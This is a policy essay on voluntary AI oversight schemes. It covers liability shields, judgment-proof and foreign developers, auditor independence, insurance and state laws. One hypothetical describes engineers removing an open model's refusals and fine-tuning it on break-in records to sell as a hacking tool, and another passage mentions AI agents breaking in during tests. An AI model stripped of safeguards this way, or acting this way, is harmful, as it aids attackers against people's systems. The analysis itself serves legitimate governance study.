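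The tests usually come too late to influence a release. CAISI published its results on Kimi K2 Thinking 36 days after Moonshot released the model, and its results on GLM-5.2 after 22 days. Kimi K3 was an exception. Moonshot offered it to users on July 16 and planned to publish the weights by July 27, and the joint assessment appeared between those dates. Moonshot could still have withheld the weights, but neither institute had the power to make it do so.

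Governments can test models without the developer's consent only while companies keep publishing the weights. Analysts expect that China may change its policy on open release as its models become more capable, according to *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026). Bresnick told Fortune that there was already talk of denying foreigners access to the most advanced Chinese models. Denying access could slow the spread of dangerous capabilities, but foreign governments would then know much less about the companies that had never agreed to testing.

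## Foreign and smaller developers

No Chinese developer has signed the European code or is known to have an agreement with CAISI, and nearly all the companies in the American schemes are large. In the five-firm example, a liability shield was worth too little to attract the small careful firm, which could not pay large damages, or the foreign firm, which the courts could not reach.

In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan separate the judgment-proof party, who cannot pay, from the "disappearing defendant", whom the victim cannot reach. Legal scholars had long treated the two as one problem. The difference matters because a small company becomes worth suing as it grows, while a foreign one becomes easier to sue as it does more business in the victim's country.

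### The judgment-proof problem

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) analyzes people and companies that cannot pay in full for the harm they cause. Someone with $30,000 treats a potential liability of $100,000 just like one of $30,000, because he loses everything either way. As a result, a company may take up an activity that it should avoid. For example, an electric utility with assets of $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars in damage. It may also spend too little on safety once the plant is running.

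The problem is usually worse under strict liability than under negligence, because taking enough care frees a company from liability only under negligence. Suppose a developer with less than $1 billion in assets has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 billion of harm, and safeguards costing $2 million would halve that chance. The safeguards would prevent $5 million of expected harm, so they are worth buying. Under strict liability, they reduce the developer's expected liability by 0.5% of its assets, so it buys them only if it has more than $400 million. Under negligence, they free it from liability, which saves it 1% of its assets on average, so it buys them if it has more than $200 million. A developer with less than $200 million has no financial reason to buy them under either rule.

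This ranking of the two rules depends on the model. Shavell assumed that precautions require effort rather than money. A later paper, *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, concluded that strict liability produces more care than negligence when precautions cost money.

Shavell also showed why people with few assets tend not to buy liability insurance. If the man with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, 70% of his premium would pay for losses he would never have had to bear. In the model, people below a certain level of wealth buy no cover, even if they dislike risk. Accepting audits in return for a safe harbor is similar to buying this insurance.

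In the joining formula, the damages a developer expects to pay each year are therefore

*H* = *r* × *p* × min(*y*, *L*),

where *L* is the size of a possible harm, *p* is its yearly probability, *y* is what the developer owns, and *r* is the chance that a claimant can sue the developer and collect. Suppose three developers each have a 1% chance a year of causing $1 billion of harm, and a scheme would remove 80% of their damages. An American company with $20 billion expects to pay $10 million a year, so the shield saves it $8 million. A startup with $5 million expects to pay $50,000 and would save $40,000. A foreign company with $20 billion, from which claimants have a 2% chance of collecting, expects to pay $200,000 and would save $160,000. The three are equally dangerous, but the shield would persuade only the first to pay $1 million for an audit.

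The shield may be worth somewhat more to the startup than this suggests. It could save legal fees, which defendants often have to pay even if they win. The founders may also have more to lose than the company's current cash. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, notes that people generally take more care if claimants could also take the profits from the risky activity. A startup that expects to be worth billions is in a similar position, although claimants cannot collect future profits if the company closes first.

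The shield also creates less moral hazard in a judgment-proof company, because fear of lawsuits was not making the company careful before it had protection.

The side effects of Shavell's remedies fall heavily on small firms. Minimum asset requirements exclude some companies that would do more good than harm. In one of his examples, a chemical plant could cause losses of several million dollars, but the expected harm is only about $100,000. Requiring $2 million in assets would shut out operators willing to pay for that expected harm. Compulsory insurance makes companies more careful if insurers can see how careful they are and charge accordingly. Otherwise, it can make them less careful, since the insurer now bears the loss. Direct safety rules avoid these problems, but regulators have to know which rules to write.

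### Chinese developers in American courts

An American court generally cannot hear a claim against a foreign company solely because the company's product did harm in the United States. The company must usually have done business there deliberately or aimed its conduct there, and the claim must relate to that activity. A Chinese developer that sells access to its model to American customers is therefore easier to sue than one that only posts its weights on a public website. It is less certain how a court would treat the second developer, since Americans downloaded the model themselves.

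A claimant who wins a lawsuit must still collect the damages. American courts can reach property in the United States, such as a bank account or money owed by American customers. To reach property in China, the claimant would have to persuade a Chinese court to recognize the judgment. A developer with few American assets could therefore lose a case and pay almost nothing. As it gains American customers, *r* rises and a liability shield becomes more valuable to it. This is true of careful and careless developers alike, so the Chinese developers most likely to want a shield are those with the most business in the United States.

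The *AI LEAD Act*, a bill that Senators Durbin and Hawley introduced in the U.S. Senate in September 2025, would require foreign developers to name an agent in the United States to accept legal papers before offering an AI system there. The attorney general could ask a court to stop a developer that did not comply. The requirement would make it easier to sue foreign developers, but not to collect damages from them. A court order might shut down an online service, but it could not recall model weights that people had already downloaded.

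The bill's rule for deployers, the companies or people that use or operate an AI system, could have more effect. A deployer could be liable in the developer's place if the developer is outside the court's jurisdiction, insolvent or otherwise impossible to hold to account. The deployer could then try to recover what it paid from the developer.

An American business using a Chinese model would then have a reason to ask how safe the model was, or to choose a developer that could pay. Shavell's 1986 paper discusses this kind of remedy, which works to the extent that the other party has assets at stake and can control whoever causes the harm. An American customer cannot control how a Chinese company trains its models, but it can buy from another developer.

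### Who signed the Seoul commitments

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024 offer no legal protection, so they are a better test of whether foreign companies will join a scheme for other reasons. Companies made them at a summit in Seoul hosted by the British and South Korean governments. According to MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, the signers promised to publish a safety framework on how they assess risks and which risks they consider intolerable. They also promised that, in extreme cases, they would not develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below intolerable levels.

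The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists sixteen original signatories and four companies that joined in February 2025, the latest update to the list.

| Home country | Signed in May 2024 | Added in February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| China | Zhipu | 01.AI, MiniMax |
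| South Korea | Naver, Samsung Electronics | |
| United Arab Emirates | G42, Technology Innovation Institute | |
| Canada | Cohere | |
| France | Mistral AI | |

Nine of the twenty signers are not American, so foreign companies will join a voluntary scheme in some circumstances. Several important Chinese developers have not signed, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Moonshot and Tencent.

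In December 2024, DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies signed a domestic pledge, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, found it strikingly similar to the Seoul text. The companies promised to test their models for severe threats, to be open about the models' abilities and limits, and to set up teams responsible for security. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, lists Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent among the signers. So at least five companies absent from the Seoul list made similar promises at home. They may have stayed off that list more because of who was asking than because of what they were asked to promise.

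Signing is also weak evidence of what a company did afterwards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* includes published frameworks from Naver, G42 and Cohere, but AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* judged in 2025 that compliance was patchy worldwide and that none of the Chinese signers had fulfilled the commitments. Zhipu, the first Chinese company to sign, now calls itself Z.ai and makes GLM-5.2, the model whose uneven refusals CAISI documented.

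AI Frontiers also noted that DeepSeek was missing from a second round of the domestic commitments. It is disputed whether that round was a new pledge or a plan for carrying out the first, so DeepSeek's absence is weak evidence that the company changed its mind.

### Supervision inside China

A Chinese developer that joins no Western oversight scheme is still subject to some compulsory rules in China. Under the Interim Measures for generative AI, a provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilize people must file with its local internet regulator, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026). The state broadcaster's *346 generative AI services registered with China's cyber authority* (2025) reported that DeepSeek was among the 346 services that had filed by the end of March 2025. The total reached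 748 by the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Another 48 filed in the next two months.

The penalties for ignoring these rules can be severe. According to the Chambers legal guide *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), the regulator may take down public services that have not filed, especially those with many users or illegal content. App stores must check compliance before they list a service. The founder of the AI service Alien Chat is under criminal prosecution over pornographic content the service generated. A developer may therefore fear its own government, which can close its main business or prosecute its managers, even if no American claimant could collect from it.

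But these rules mainly govern content. According to DLA Piper's law firm guide *Artificial Intelligence in China*, rules on services that imitate human companions forbid output that endangers national security, spreads rumors or promotes violence or obscenity, and ban virtual companions for minors. A service could pass such checks and still help a foreign user break into a company's network. However, an amendment to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 also calls for more AI risk monitoring, assessment and safety oversight.

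Chinese officials have recently paid more attention to severe dangers from AI. In September 2026, Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organization, reported in its newsletter *AI Safety in China* that China's AI regulator had flagged the risks of losing control of AI and of its use in biology. In July, President Xi Jinping called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems to keep AI under human control, though speeches impose no duties on developers. MIRI, an American institute that campaigns for international limits on AI, quotes this speech in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI compiled this list of encouraging statements to show that China is willing to cooperate, so it is not a balanced survey.

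China also has an opt-in scheme. CAICT, a government research academy, has invited Chinese companies to register for safety assessments, according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* in ChinAI, a newsletter of translated Chinese documents. The selection problem could arise there too, with careful companies registering and others staying away.

It is harder to judge how well any of this works. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* found that, in both China and the United States, the bodies with authority are often not the ones with the expertise to evaluate frontier models. Chinese developers also report serious incidents to the authorities rather than the public, as Colville noted, so foreigners cannot tell whether regulators find and correct dangerous faults. These companies are not unsupervised, but Chinese oversight gives little assurance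 to an American hospital using one of their models.

### What joining costs a small company

Some audit costs do not depend on a company's size, such as those of documenting tests, answering the auditor's questions and having a lawyer read the terms. If this work costs $500,000 a year, it takes 0.05% of the revenue of a company with sales of $1 billion and 10% of the revenue of one with sales of $5 million. With a shield that removes 80% of damages, a company would need to expect at least $625,000 a year in damages for the shield alone to cover the cost, while the startup in the earlier example expected $50,000.

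These figures are invented, and an audit might cost a small company less because it has fewer models and simpler systems. But other burdens would also be greater for a small company. While the government held a model for review under the June 2026 executive order, a large developer could work on its other models, but a startup with only one might have little else to do.

Small companies also have less access to officials. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed a draft of the framework in late July and submitted edits, according to a Politico report that Gioino cites. But Semafor reported on the morning of the August 4 briefing that those companies had not yet seen the details. Both reports could be accurate if the final text differed from the draft. A White House official told Politico that the administration was engaging with "many more" companies.

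Only a handful of companies attended the briefing, a source told Nolan, who wrote that those companies agreed to the arrangement. Semafor had noted that if the framework stayed unpublished, companies without a briefing could face a complicated choice about whether to opt in. They could not estimate the cost of joining or the value of any relief, or even tell whether their models qualified. The invited companies may also have had trouble telling whether their models were covered. Nolan's source said officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk", two of the terms that reportedly determined coverage.

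This secrecy changes what outsiders can infer from membership. In Akerlof's used-car market, every owner knew the price and decided whether to sell. When officials choose whom to brief, the members may be the companies that officials already know, so a startup's absence is not good evidence that it is careless, though customers may still treat it that way.

Small firms may still have lost little in practice in August, because the framework covered only the most powerful closed models, which few small companies make. The loss would grow if officials later lowered the threshold or if the framework became the basis for a binding law. The companies that edited the draft would then have helped write the rules for competitors that had never seen it.

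### Are these the riskiest firms?

Most foreign and smaller developers are not close to the frontier in capability. The best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, trail the best closed ones, and most small companies cannot afford to train a model that strong. The leading Chinese laboratories are an exception, since they are close enough to the frontier for their mistakes to matter. They lag by several months, so today's Chinese models can do most of what worried people about American ones earlier in the year.

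Developers' precautions are harder to compare. Under Shavell's analysis, a company with little to lose would take fewer precautions, but lawsuits are only one reason to take them. Judging by headlines in Concordia AI's newsletter in autumn 2026, Chinese developers have made some efforts, including a staged release of GLM-5.3, curbs on Kimi's use in cyberattacks and a new safety department at ByteDance. But a government-affiliated Chinese think tank found that most of the coding models it tested lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*.

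The large American companies are not a high standard for judging foreign and smaller developers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five of the large companies had published fuller safety frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. Some still lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clear rules on who makes decisions. The best-known break-ins by AI agents also happened during tests of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Small companies run far fewer agents, so they have had fewer chances to cause such accidents, and they may be less likely to notice one.

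Foreign and small developers are clearly worse only in their ability to pay damages. Being unable to pay doesn't itself cause harm, but it weakens one reason to be careful and leaves victims without compensation. A startup with a weak model and few users might be unable to pay any damages, yet be much less dangerous than a rich company whose product reaches millions of people.

The claim that the riskiest firms stay out of opt-in oversight is too broad if it refers to all foreign and small developers. It is more plausible for the few that have a strong model, take little care, and have little to lose. The cost of training a strong model used to keep most small companies out of this group, but a company can now download one.

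### A small team with a strong open model

Suppose six engineers download a strong open-weight model, train it further on records of successful break-ins and remove its refusals. They sell the result as an automated security tester. The company that trained the original model paid for almost all of the product's capability, so the team needs little money. It has $3 million and no safety staff.

Suppose also that each year there is a 2% chance that someone uses the product to do $200 million of damage. The expected harm is $4 million a year, but the team expects to pay only $60,000 a year because it has only $3 million to lose. A shield that removed 80% of its damages would save it $48,000 a year, which would not pay for much of an audit. The team also falls outside the existing federal schemes. It has no agreement with CAISI, and the August framework reportedly leaves out open models.

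Under the AI LEAD Act, the team would probably count as a developer, since the bill's definition includes anyone who designs, produces or substantially modifies an AI system. A modification is substantial only if it changes the system's purpose, use or design and the original developer did not authorize or reasonably anticipate it. Open-weight developers expect people to train their models further, so the team might argue that its changes don't qualify, but it would still have produced the product it sells. If the team could not pay, a business that had deployed the product might have to pay instead. If a criminal had deployed it, however, the victim could collect only from the criminal.

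The team may not add much danger. A skilled attacker could download the same model and remove the refusals himself, so most of the harm was already possible after the original release. The product matters more to attackers without those skills, who now only need to pay for it. To know how much difference the team made, researchers would have to compare what unskilled people can do with the product and with the original model.

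Some kinds of pressure would still matter to the team. If banks and hospitals refused to buy a security tester without an independent audit, the team would lose sales it was counting on, which would cost it far more than the lawsuits it expects.

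## What happens when developers choose their own examiner

Customers who insist on an independent audit may have no say in who performs it. In most American proposals that rely on private auditors, the developer chooses and pays one of several licensed firms. Under an opt-in scheme like this, developers sort themselves twice, first when they decide whether to join and again when they choose an auditor.

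Suppose the government in the five-firm example licensed both the strict reviewers and the weak ones, and a certificate from either removed 80% of a developer's damages. The careless large firm, which stays out when strict review is the only option, would join through the weak reviewers. The careful large firm would have a reason to drop its safeguards and use the weak reviewers too, as it did under weak review alone. Licensing strict reviewers therefore does little good while weak ones offer the same relief.

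### The case for competing regulators

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, make the main argument for competition among private regulators in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They think governments lack the technical knowledge to write detailed rules for AI, while the industry bodies that have it don't answer to voters. Under their plan, a government would decide what outcome it wants, such as a low rate of fraudulent bank transactions or self-driving car accidents. Private regulators would work out how to achieve it, and the government would license them and audit their results.

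Hadfield and Clark expect competition to attract investment in new methods of oversight. For example, a private regulator of banks might build software that automatically samples each bank's transactions. Hadfield and Clark doubt that the public sector would build such tools. Private regulators could also work in many countries, with a license from each.

Their plan would require companies to buy the services of a licensed regulator, so a careless company could look for a lenient one but could not go without one. Ball borrowed much of the plan but made joining voluntary and added the safe harbor.

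In an earlier version, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), Clark and Hadfield argued that private regulators would compete on things like cost and efficiency rather than quality, because each would have to achieve the outcomes the government required to keep its license.

This works if the government can measure the outcomes. A bank handles so many transactions that lenient regulation would soon affect its fraud figures, but severe AI accidents are rare. Suppose a strict regulator has five clients, each with a 0.5% chance of a serious accident in a year, and a lenient regulator has five clients with a 2% chance each. Over five years, the strict regulator has an 88% chance of a clean record and the lenient one has a 60% chance, so the government could not tell from a clean record which kind of regulator it was auditing.

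Ball suggests that once more data exist, lawmakers could set numerical targets for private regulators, such as a number of incidents causing injury or property damage. Until then, a government would have to judge the regulators' methods, which requires technical knowledge that Hadfield and Clark think governments lack.

### Whether a government would revoke a license

Ball's main safeguard against lenient private regulators is that developers would lose their safe harbor if the regulator that certified them lost its license. The government commission could revoke a license for negligence, such as ignoring a developer's violations. In his example, Companies A and B both want certification from Regulator C because it is the most lenient. Regulator C oversees Company B poorly, and Company B's models cause a major harm. The commission revokes the license, and Company A loses its safe harbor too.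 Both companies therefore have a reason to avoid a lax regulator.

Ball calls revocation "a blunt instrument" and says he designed it that way so the commission would use it only for serious misconduct. But a commission might hesitate even then. Revocation could expose several major developers to misuse lawsuits at once, and Ball warns that one bad court ruling could set back the American AI industry while it competes with China. Commissioners who agreed with him would be reluctant to invite such lawsuits. The president and Congress would appoint some of the commissioners, and would hear complaints from the companies and their investors. Company A could also say, perhaps fairly, that it had done nothing wrong.

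The number of clients matters too. Revoking a regulator's license would cause little trouble if it had one small client, but could be almost unthinkable if it certified most of the industry. Developers that choose the same lax regulator might therefore be safer than a developer that chose it alone, which is the opposite of what Ball intends.

The June 2026 order against Anthropic showed that the US government will act harshly against a single developer, but the government has never had to decide whether to withdraw a benefit from several large developers at once. A commission would probably be more willing to use milder penalties, such as fining the regulator, but these would give Company A less reason to care which regulator it chose.

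Even a credible threat of revocation would affect careful and careless firms differently. Suppose the weak reviewers in the five-firm example charge $2 million a year less than the strict ones, and that a client would lose its protection for the whole year if their license were revoked. The careful large firm would switch to the strict reviewers once the yearly chance of revocation passed about 6%. The careless firm would stay with the weak reviewers until the chance passed 58%, because the strict ones would probably catch it. A moderate risk of revocation would thus leave the weak reviewers with only the careless clients. The commission might then find it easier to revoke the license, but the careless firm would remain protected until it did.

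### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, objects to letting developers choose and pay their auditors. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay that the institute republished, argues that the arrangement gives auditors a financial incentive that might clash with high safety standards. The objection also applies to compulsory audits, including those in the FRONTIER Act, the July 2026 House bill that succeeded the draft Great American AI Act, and to a pilot program that Connecticut enacted in spring 2026. Connecticut may approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs), whose certificates would help a company in court but not shield it entirely.

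The best evidence on this objection comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly audit. They hired and paid private auditors, who visited three times a year and reported pollution readings to the state's pollution control board. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, run with the board, to change this arrangement.

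On paper, the existing system had strong safeguards. Auditors needed scientific qualifications, and an audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The board could decertify an auditor whose reports proved inaccurate and void its reports on other plants, much as Ball's commission could end the protection of a lax regulator's other clients. A plant that filed no report could face closure. In practice, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), a report by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues for their funder, found that about three in ten of the plants studied filed none each year, often without punishment. The board thought the audits too unreliable to use for enforcement, so its reviews were mostly a formality.

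Plants and auditors said that an audit report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, then about $200. Carrying out a thorough audit cost roughly 20,000 to 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. Many of the auditors with the best reputations had cut back or closed their auditing businesses because they could not produce accurate reports at a profit, just as the owners of good cars in Akerlof's example leave the market when the price is too low.

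The experiment covered 473 plants. Half kept the existing system, and the researchers made four changes for the other half:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees per plant in the first year.
- Independent technical teams repeated the measurements from a random 20% of the auditors' visits, without warning the plant.
- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per plant, depending on how accurate they were.

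Under the old system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a plant met the pollution standard. For particles in smoke, 73% of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit, compared with 19% of the independent teams' readings. The four changes made auditors 80% less likely to report false compliance. The plants also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the board saved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

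Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully on the plants the researchers had assigned to them. This suggests that their leniency came largely from the terms of the job. A government could therefore license only reputable AI auditors and still get lenient audits if developers hired them.

Duflo and colleagues could not separate the effects of the four changes. Random assignment may have mattered less than the repeat measurements or the higher pay, although non-experimental evidence from the second year suggests that linking pay to accuracy helped. The researchers also raised the number of government inspections at some plants from about two to four a year. In their preliminary results, this did not significantly reduce pollution.

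The repeat measurements would be hard to copy for some parts of an AI audit. A second auditor could rerun a test of a model's hacking ability, just as an independent team could measure the same chimney a week later. But two honest auditors might disagree about whether a developer's safeguards or internal controls were adequate, so a government could not easily base auditors' pay on accuracy.

Gujarat's audits were also compulsory, so a plant could not lawfully avoid an unwelcome auditor by leaving the scheme. In an opt-in scheme, the careless large firm in the example would refuse to join if the government assigned it a strict reviewer. Random assignment would therefore stop it from shopping for a certificate but leave it outside the scheme.

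### Rules on auditor pay in two American texts

California's SB 813, which makes an audit relevant evidence in a lawsuit, lets the developer pay its auditor, called an independent verification organization (IVO). According to the bill text on GovBuddy, an IVO may accept reasonable market rates, but neither whether it is paid nor how much may depend on the audit's result. When the state sets its criteria for IVOs, it must consider whether an auditor manages its conflicts of interest and reaches its conclusions free from the client's control. It must also create a procedure for suspending or terminating IVOs that takes conflicts of interest into account. Each IVO must report yearly on any funding changes relevant to its independence.

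Anthropic's draft federal bill, which Politico obtained in October 2026, takes a similar approach to pay. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the outcome, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Developers covered by the bill would have to be evaluated. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Baker Botts stresses in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) that this is an early, private draft, so its terms may change.

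| Arrangement | Who picks the auditor | Who pays | Main check on the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball's plan | Developer | Developer | Revoking a license ends protection for all its clients |
| SB 813 | Developer | Developer, at market rates | No pay tied to results; the state can end the designation |
| Anthropic's draft | Apparently the developer | Developer | No pay tied to results; registration with the Commerce Department |
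| Gujarat, old system | Plant | Plant | Possible decertification; a three-year limit on each client |
| Gujarat, experiment | Researchers, at random | Central pool | Repeat measurements; more pay for accuracy |

The two American texts differ more on what happens after a bad finding. Under Anthropic's draft, an evaluator that found an imminent risk of the most serious kinds would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours. SB 813 requires independent verification organizations to report on their methods and funding, but not to tell the state what they found at a particular company. A California developer that disliked its audit could keep the result to itself and hire another auditor. Anthropic's draft would also override state rules on third-party audits, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, so it could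 displace some of California's law.

A ban on result-based fees prevents a developer from openly buying a good report, but it does not stop the developer from replacing a strict auditor. An auditor that hopes to earn $1 million a year from a client for several years could lose that income by writing a harsh first report, even if the fee for that report is fixed. The danger is greater for small auditors. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* notes that many AI assessors are small organizations and therefore at risk of becoming dependent on the companies they assess.

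Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored SB 813, judges OpenAI's federal proposal weaker than Anthropic's on independence in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, because developers would hire their own auditors without government licensing or financial-independence rules. Fathom has an interest in the licensed-auditor model, but it treats the choice between a single independent verification organization (IVO) and a competitive market as an open question. A single IVO would stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor, but it would also end the competition that Hadfield and Clark wanted.

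### Making an insurer the examiner

The essay in AI Frontiers proposes mandatory liability insurance instead, because an insurer can lose its own money if it misjudges a developer. An auditor paid $1 million to certify a careless developer could keep the fee after an accident, while an insurer paid a $1 million premium to cover the same developer might owe hundreds of millions. The insurer would therefore want an accurate report from any auditor it hired to inspect the developer.

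Trout, the researcher at an AI insurance company, examines when insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh the moral hazard that insurance creates. His first condition is that companies already take too little care, for example because they could not pay for a disaster, are racing rivals, or underestimate rare dangers. He sees much less room for improvement with small risks and accidents involving a company's own products, because market pressure already gives companies some reason to be careful.

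A post by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) illustrates the first condition with fire insurance. Making one house fire-resistant also protects the neighbors, but the owner has little reason to count that benefit. An insurer that covers most of the neighborhood also benefits from the protection to the other houses it covers. An insurer that covered most frontier developers might similarly pay for safety research that no single developer would fund.

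The insurer must also be able to influence its clients. It can charge careless companies more, leave them to bear part of each loss, monitor them or refuse to cover them. Whether it does depends on the structure of the market and the type of risk, client and insurer. Trout notes that critics have found insurers that underpriced risks to win market share, or encouraged clients to tick boxes and hide information. Developers could therefore shop for a lenient insurer, much as they could for a lenient auditor, at least until large claims arrived.

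To avoid this, Trout proposes a narrow mandate that would lead to a single specialized insurer covering a few major developers for catastrophic losses. Ideally, the insurer would be a mutual, owned by the companies it insures. Each developer would then bear part of the cost of its rivals' accidents and have a reason to want strict inspections. He would ban pure captives, insurers that companies set up to cover themselves, because a developer with a captive would in effect be its own examiner. He thinks such a market is unlikely to form unless the government intervenes.

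Insurers may not want to act as examiners. CSIS, a Washington think tank, says in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that insurers cannot see which AI models their clients run or whether the controls those clients claim to have exist, so they cannot price moral hazard or adverse selection. CSIS adds that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and that insurers never developed a way to verify clients' security that would have let them control risk. These problems mostly concern businesses that use AI, and an insurer with only a few developers as clients could inspect each one closely. But it would have almost no past catastrophes to base its prices on, and it would need to hire from the same small pool of experts as the auditors.

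## Ways to change who joins

An opt-in scheme examines only the developers that apply, however good its examiners are. Governments can try to bring in the rest by putting firms that refuse at a disadvantage, imposing duties on every developer, changing the relief offered to participants, or working through the companies that buy or run AI models. Each method affects some kinds of firm but not others.

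### A cost of staying out

In the five-firm example, only the careful large firm joined under strict review. If staying out cost every firm an extra $50 million a year, perhaps through lost customers or stricter default rules, each firm's gain from joining would rise by $50 million a year.

| Firm | Expected harm | Gain from joining under strict review | Gain when staying out costs 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
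| Careful large firm | 40 | +8 | +58, joins |
| Careless large firm | 120 | −44 | +6, joins |
| Small careful firm | 30 | −20 | +30, joins |
| Foreign firm beyond the courts | 80 | −38 | +12, joins only if the cost reaches it |
| Open-weight firm | 60 | −152 | −102, stays out |

Members now account for 58% of expected harm (190 of 330), up from 12%. If the government can make the foreign firm bear the cost too, the share rises to 82%. Two of these decisions are close. The careless firm joins with a 60% chance of a serious finding but would stay out if that chance were above 63%. The foreign firm joins at an assumed 10% chance but would decline at 16%.

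The cost of refusing could also change how the careless firm behaves. Suppose safeguards as good as the careful firm's would cost it $100 million a year (all amounts below are in millions of dollars a year). They would save it 80 in damages without a scheme and be worth 88 under strict review alone, so in either case it doesn't buy them. Once refusal costs 50, the firm's cheapest option without safeguards is to join and pay 164: 24 in damages, 20 for compliance and 120 in expected losses from a bad finding. With safeguards it would pay 32. Safeguards now save it 132, more than they cost, so it buys them, and the industry's expected harm falls from 330 to 250. Coverage also falls, to 44%, because the members now cause less harm.

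Only the careful large firm does better than it would with no scheme. It also no longer risks losing sales to a careless rival that skips the review, since the rival joins. The small careful firm joins because refusing would be worse, and ends up $20 million a year poorer despite its good safeguards.

In practice, a penalty would rarely cost every firm the same amount. A startup with $5 million cannot pay a $50 million fine or a large damages award. The threat of lost sales would deter it more, because a startup usually hopes to earn far more than it owns. The open-weight firm would join only if refusing cost it more than $152 million a year, and a penalty that large would hardly leave joining voluntary for any firm.

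### Mandatory floors

Mandatory minimum requirements apply whether or not a developer joins a voluntary program, so they limit what a firm can gain by staying out. In the EU, the AI Act applies even to developers that don't sign the code of practice. The United States has no federal equivalent, but some states have passed laws of this kind.

California's SB 53 covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. They must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and follow it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, puts similar duties on companies of that size and gives them 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315 adds a yearly outside audit.

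In the five-firm example, a revenue threshold would exempt the small firm, and American courts still couldn't reach the foreign one. The floor would apply to the other three, which account for 67% of the harm. One of them is the open-weight firm, which stayed out even when refusing cost it 50.

Developers can also build strong models without crossing a computing threshold. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) cites research by Pistillo and Villalobos on four ways to do this: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using more computing power when the model runs. A model that tries a problem many times and picks the best answer may match one that took far more computing power to train. The six engineers who turned an open model into a hacking tool would fall outside all three state laws, because they did very little training and had almost no revenue.

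Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the advocacy group that urged Trump to publish the June framework, proposes a different threshold in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. It would cover developers that have trained a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. A spending test would cover a well-funded startup with few customers, which a revenue test misses, but it would still exempt the six engineers.

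ARI also objects that current state laws don't ensure that a company's safety framework is adequate. A careless developer can comply by publishing a weak framework and following it. ARI would therefore have the government set minimum standards, then check that each developer's framework meets them and that the developer follows it. The existing state laws mainly require developers to make public promises, which helps outsiders compare companies but would not make a careless large firm change much.

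#### The federal proposals

The Great American AI Act, a House draft of June 2026, would have applied to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would have required them to publish frameworks explaining how they handle "catastrophic risk", defined as a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage. Breaking the safety requirements could have cost a developer up to $1 million a day, which for most large companies is a far greater threat than the loss of goodwill.

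Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced its successor, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and stop states from adding their own duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. On November 19, Trahan published a summary of changes that would allow stricter state laws, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported ten days later that she had not released the full text. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would also require disclosures and audits when a company uses AI systems to build new ones with little human involvement.

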